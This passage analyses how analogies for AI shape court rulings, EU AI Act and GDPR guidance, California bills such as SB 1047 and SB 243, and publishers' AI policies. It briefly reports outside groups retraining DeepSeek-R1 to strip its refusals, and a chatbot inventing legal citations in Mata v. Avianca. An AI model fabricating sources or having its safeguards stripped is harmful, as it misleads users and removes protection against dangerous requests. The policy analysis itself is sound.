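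In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the parties disputed whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself in 2024. The company compared its chatbots' conversations to video games and other expression that the First Amendment protects. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument so early in the case, writing that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech.

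Conway also allowed Garcia to pursue claims that the app was a defective product, but only for defects in its design, not for the ideas it expressed. This distinction is easier to apply to missing age checks than to a chatbot's tendency to sound affectionate, which is both a design choice and something users encounter as words. Conway was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so she assumed Garcia's factual claims were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether those claims were true.

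A deflationary description helped the plaintiff in Garcia's case, but a human-like one might have helped the company in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on the site contradicted this. When Moffatt asked for the money, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

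The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 it rejected the argument. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and ruled that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

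The decision does not bind other courts. The chatbot may not have run on a large language model, since Moffatt used it in November 2022. The tribunal did not need to know whether it did, because its reasoning depended on Air Canada's duty to take reasonable care that the information it gave customers was accurate. The tribunal also saw no reason why Moffatt should have had to check one part of the website against another.

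## Analogies in laws, regulators' guidance and institutional rules

Unlike judges, who have to fit a new technology into existing rules, lawmakers and regulators can write new ones. An analogy can therefore influence them earlier, even before anyone has decided that a rule is needed. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* describes five points at which analogies can have this influence.

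First, comparisons can affect innovation. Calling electric vehicles "computers on wheels" may have helped keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. Second, comparisons affect which experts study a technology. Lawyers, for example, engaged more with software once people compared code to legal text. Third, comparisons affect which problems reach the political agenda. Campaigners won support for bans on blinding lasers and landmines by emphasising the injuries they cause, but had less success with "killer robots". Fourth, a comparison can suggest a type of policy. Treating AI as a product points to product safety law, which may miss harm to fundamental rights. Fifth, comparisons can affect the wording of laws and how courts interpret them.

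Maas also lists 55 analogies for AI and the issues that each brings to policymakers' attention. These are a few of them:

| Comparison | Issues it suggests |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete or a parrot | Bias, imitation of intelligence, fundamental limits |
| Ordinary IT product | Procurement, product safety, existing software rules |
| Black box | Explanations, accountability, loss of control |
| Companion | Privacy, excessive trust, deception, human dignity |
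| Legal entity | Limited legal personhood, for instance to settle liability |
| Strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Rivalry between states, proliferation |

Maas relies mostly on historical cases, in which it is hard to tell whether a comparison caused a decision. For example, the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and later set up Cyber Command. But it may have used the word because it already wanted a larger role in cybersecurity. A comparison is more likely to have influenced a rule if the rule's reasoning depends on it, and less likely if people who accept the comparison support opposite rules.

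### Spreadsheets and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to "AI systems", so its definition of that term determines which software it covers. Much of the definition would fit almost any program, but it excludes ordinary software mainly by requiring that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

In the EU's AI Act, "infers" has to mean more than turning inputs into outputs, because a spreadsheet does that too. In *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission explains that the word also covers how developers build a system, whether they have it learn from data or draw conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded. One of the Commission's examples of learning is a language model that predicts the next token, so being "just a next-token predictor" is a reason to apply the Act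 to a system.

The introductory text of the EU's AI Act already excluded systems based solely on rules defined by people. The European Commission used standard spreadsheet software without AI features only as an example of this exclusion, classing it as basic data processing. The version of GPT-2 that runs in Excel would presumably count as an AI system, even though Excel alone would not, because the model's weights were learned in training rather than written by people.

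It is harder to classify simple methods that do learn from data. Logistic regression is in effect a single artificial neuron whose function turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \cdots + w_nx_n + b)}}$$

A public authority could use logistic regression to estimate how likely someone is to qualify for a benefit. The Commission excludes linear and logistic regression from the definition when they are used to improve or speed up established optimisation methods. It accepts that such models can infer, but says they don't go beyond basic data processing. It treats many years of use as one sign of this.

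The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) criticised this reasoning in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (February 2025). It argued that a method that can infer isn't basic, because the Act's introductory text describes the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing. ICCL also argued that how long people have used a method is irrelevant, and that logistic regression falls under the Act when it helps decide who receives public assistance, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The Commission kept the disputed wording in the version it issued in July 2025.

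ICCL's objection is persuasive, because an old method can wrongly deny someone a benefit as easily as a new one. The Commission's examples are also inconsistent, because it lists search methods among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that searches possible moves with a standard algorithm. In these borderline cases, resemblance to familiar software seems to affect whether a system counts as AI, since the Commission treats long use as evidence that it doesn't.

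The practical effect is limited. The guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act anyway. A chatbot's developer may also have duties under a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

### Does a model contain personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see, correct and sometimes delete data about them. The data must relate to an identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such data, people may have rights over the model itself, not only over what a chatbot writes.

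Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. Its example is the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). A model breaks the name into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". It learns that in some contexts "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he", the ending of "Mühe" ("effort"), does. The authority regards this as a fact about language, not about anyone called Mia Müller.

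Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) contrasted tokens with the number on a library card. The number is personal data for anyone who can look up its owner in the library's records, whereas a token such as "ller" doesn't refer to anybody. The authority also rejected a comparison with encryption, because no key can turn a model's weights back into the complete training data. It cited its Danish counterpart, which had compared a model to a statistical report of only aggregate results.

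The argument from tokens would apply equally to an address book, whose individual letters don't refer to anybody even though their arrangement does. The authority's stronger claim is that training preserves only general patterns. This is true of most text, but some models have memorised nearly all of a few novels, and a model could retain a sentence about a person in the same way.

HmbBfDI acknowledged that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce personal information from their training data. It doubted that this made the weights personal data, because extracting the information usually takes a deliberate attack. Under the law, data is personal only if someone can be identified by means that people are reasonably likely to use, and the authority thought such attacks might be illegal or take disproportionate effort.

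Ireland's authority then asked for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to have the GDPR applied consistently across countries. National authorities had no common position at the time. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a mathematical form that hides its connection to a person. A model trained on personal data is therefore not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data developers used, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that data from the model or that a query could produce it, intentionally or not. Authorities have to check this case by case.

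The two approaches lead to different results if a developer trained a model unlawfully. Under HmbBfDI's approach, the unlawful training doesn't affect whether another company may use the model. The EDPB expects that company to make appropriate checks on how the developer trained it, unless the model is anonymous. The two largely agree about a chatbot's output. HmbBfDI also accepts that someone can demand a correction from the organisation that runs a chatbot if the chatbot gives false information about them. This agreement may be why *Do LLMs store personal data?*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called storage the wrong question.

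Later statements have mostly moved towards the EDPB's view. The French authority, CNIL (2025), said that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data because they can memorise it. In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, it tells developers how to assess and document the likelihood of identifying someone from a model. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), said that language models can reproduce personal information word for word.

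The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), which cover all kinds of data, weaken two of the arguments behind the Hamburg position. Under the draft, aggregate data can relate to a person if some technique reveals information about that person, so comparing a model to a statistical report doesn't establish that the model is anonymous. Banning an attack also doesn't make it unlikely if there is evidence that people ignore such bans. The draft also allows the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another that has the means to identify people. If authorities apply this to models, whether a model is anonymous may depend on who holds its weights.

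A central step in HmbBfDI's argument depended on comparing tokens with library card numbers, though the regulator may have favoured its conclusion beforehand. It reasoned that because tokens don't point to a person as a card number does, it didn't need to ask what means of identification are available. That is the main question under the EDPB's test, and researchers can help answer it by trying to extract data from a particular model.

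### "Regulating mathematics"

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of powerful models to guard against "critical harms". An early version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), also covered companies that provide the computing power for training. KQED reported that the bill would have affected only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

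Critics of the bill included large technology companies, investors, startups, open-source groups and the researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun (Fortune, 2024). Many objected that it focused on models themselves. The bluntest version of this objection is that a model is only mathematics, or only software, so a law about models regulates mathematics.

A model is a file of numbers, but so are malware and digital photographs, and laws restrict what people may do with both. Because the description fits every file, it can't show which ones need rules. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on companies that spent very large sums on training, but it wouldn't have restricted anyone's use of a formula.

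Ng made a better argument, which doesn't depend on calling a model mathematics. He told KQED that the bill addressed "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". The same model can help one person fix a security flaw and another exploit it, and its developer can't foresee every use. But rules for applications leave a gap if a developer publishes a model's weights. Outside groups retrained or edited DeepSeek-R1 to reduce its refusals, and someone could remove safeguards against dangerous requests in the same way. Only the developer can test such a model before others have it. Legislators can regulate both applications and models, as the EU does with its rules for high-risk uses and general-purpose models.

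Some of the dispute was about the bill's contents. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) accused opponents of misstating which developers the bill covered, how sure they had to be that a model was safe, when they had to be able to shut a model down, and what would count as perjury. People can settle these disagreements by reading the bill, but reading it won't settle whether a model is "really" mathematics.

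Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, complained in a statement from his office that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Newsom's objection resembles Ng's, and neither relies on the comparison with mathematics. Many opponents also had commercial reasons to resist the bill. The comparison therefore looks more like a slogan for a position opponents already held than a cause of the veto.

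The analogy has not kept later laws from regulating companies because of the models they build. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws are less demanding than SB 1047.

### A word predictor that needs rules

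In early 2023 Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, delivered the first AI-written speech in the House of Representatives. He later told Morning Consult for *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* that AI "can't reason about the world" and is "a word prediction algorithm". Auchincloss wanted regulation, though an opponent could have used the same description to argue that such a program needed no special rules. He based his case for acting early on a comparison with social media, which had come to influence much of public and private life before anyone had it under control.

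People who think of a chatbot as "just autocomplete" expect confident mistakes, and may therefore want strict consumer protection, such as accuracy tests, clear warnings and compensation for anyone who follows bad advice. The same people may dismiss catastrophic risks because they assume that a word predictor can't have goals or resist being turned off. These views are consistent with each other. To support consumer protection, however, people must also assume that users will rely on the answers and that companies can reduce the harm. Those who dismiss catastrophic risks must also assume that AI could cause a catastrophe only by pursuing goals of its own.

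The second assumption is doubtful, because a person could use a model's text to build a weapon or attack a power grid, and an agent can run a destructive command by mistake. Lin argues that treating models as parrots leads people to underestimate the risks from unreliability, misuse and scale, while treating them as near-persons diverts attention to premature debates about AI rights. Describing models as human-like doesn't settle which policy to choose either. Someone who believes that a chatbot has goals might want to restrict it because it could be dangerous, or protect it because it could suffer.

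### Companions and legal persons

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates "companion chatbots". It defines them partly by their human-like replies and their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator has to say that it is AI. Operators also need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. New York has a similar law.

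SB 243 uses the companion comparison to describe how people use chatbots, without addressing whether a chatbot can be a friend. It requires the operator to correct one false conclusion users might draw from the comparison, that the chatbot is human. The comparison also helps determine which products the law covers. A bot that a business uses only for customer service is exempt, but a general assistant that people confide in may be covered even if its maker never calls it a companion. Reminders that the chatbot is software may do little for users who already know this and have become attached to it anyway.

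Other laws deny AI legal personhood. Idaho passed one in 2022 that also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. These lists suggest that legislators were also thinking of campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals. Idaho passed its law months before ChatGPT's release, so experience with the chatbot can't explain it.

Legal personhood doesn't imply a mind, since companies have it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. A legislature may reject this idea simply to keep responsibility with manufacturers and users, as the tribunal kept it with Air Canada. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, goes further and would declare AI systems nonsentient, although a legislature can't settle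 by vote whether a system feels anything.

### Publishers' AI policies

Lin examined the wording of the instructions for authors on language models that the publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA) were using in April 2026. Lin supports their main requirements, which are to disclose AI use, check citations and protect confidential material, but criticises several of the reasons they give.

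Some statements imply that a model's training method or the date of its training data determines its reliability. APS warns that models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible", and both SAGE and APS warn that training data may be out of date. Lin objects that this leaves out searches, other tools and checking. The warnings are still true as written, because they cover only what can happen or what some models do, but they don't include guidance for authors on how to check a particular answer.

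APA also says that the organisation running an AI system will probably have access to whatever users enter. This is good advice for many commercial chatbots but wrong for a model that a researcher runs on their own computer. A reviewer with a confidential manuscript needs to know where a particular product would store it and who could see it, and a general warning about AI doesn't include those details.

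SAGE and APS also state that language models can't replicate "human creative and critical thinking". Lin would replace this with questions about how reliably a system performs a specific task. The statement isn't needed to justify the rules, because authors should check their citations for invented sources however creative a model is. Since lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed citations that a chatbot had made up, courts have also had to choose whether to target fabricated sources or regulate AI more broadly. According to Lin, some of the resulting orders regulate "AI use" in general.

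Journals' AI policies seem to have had little effect so far, whatever the reasoning behind them. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70 per cent of journals had adopted an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure. AI-assisted writing kept increasing, few authors disclosed it, and its frequency did not differ detectably between journals with and without a policy.
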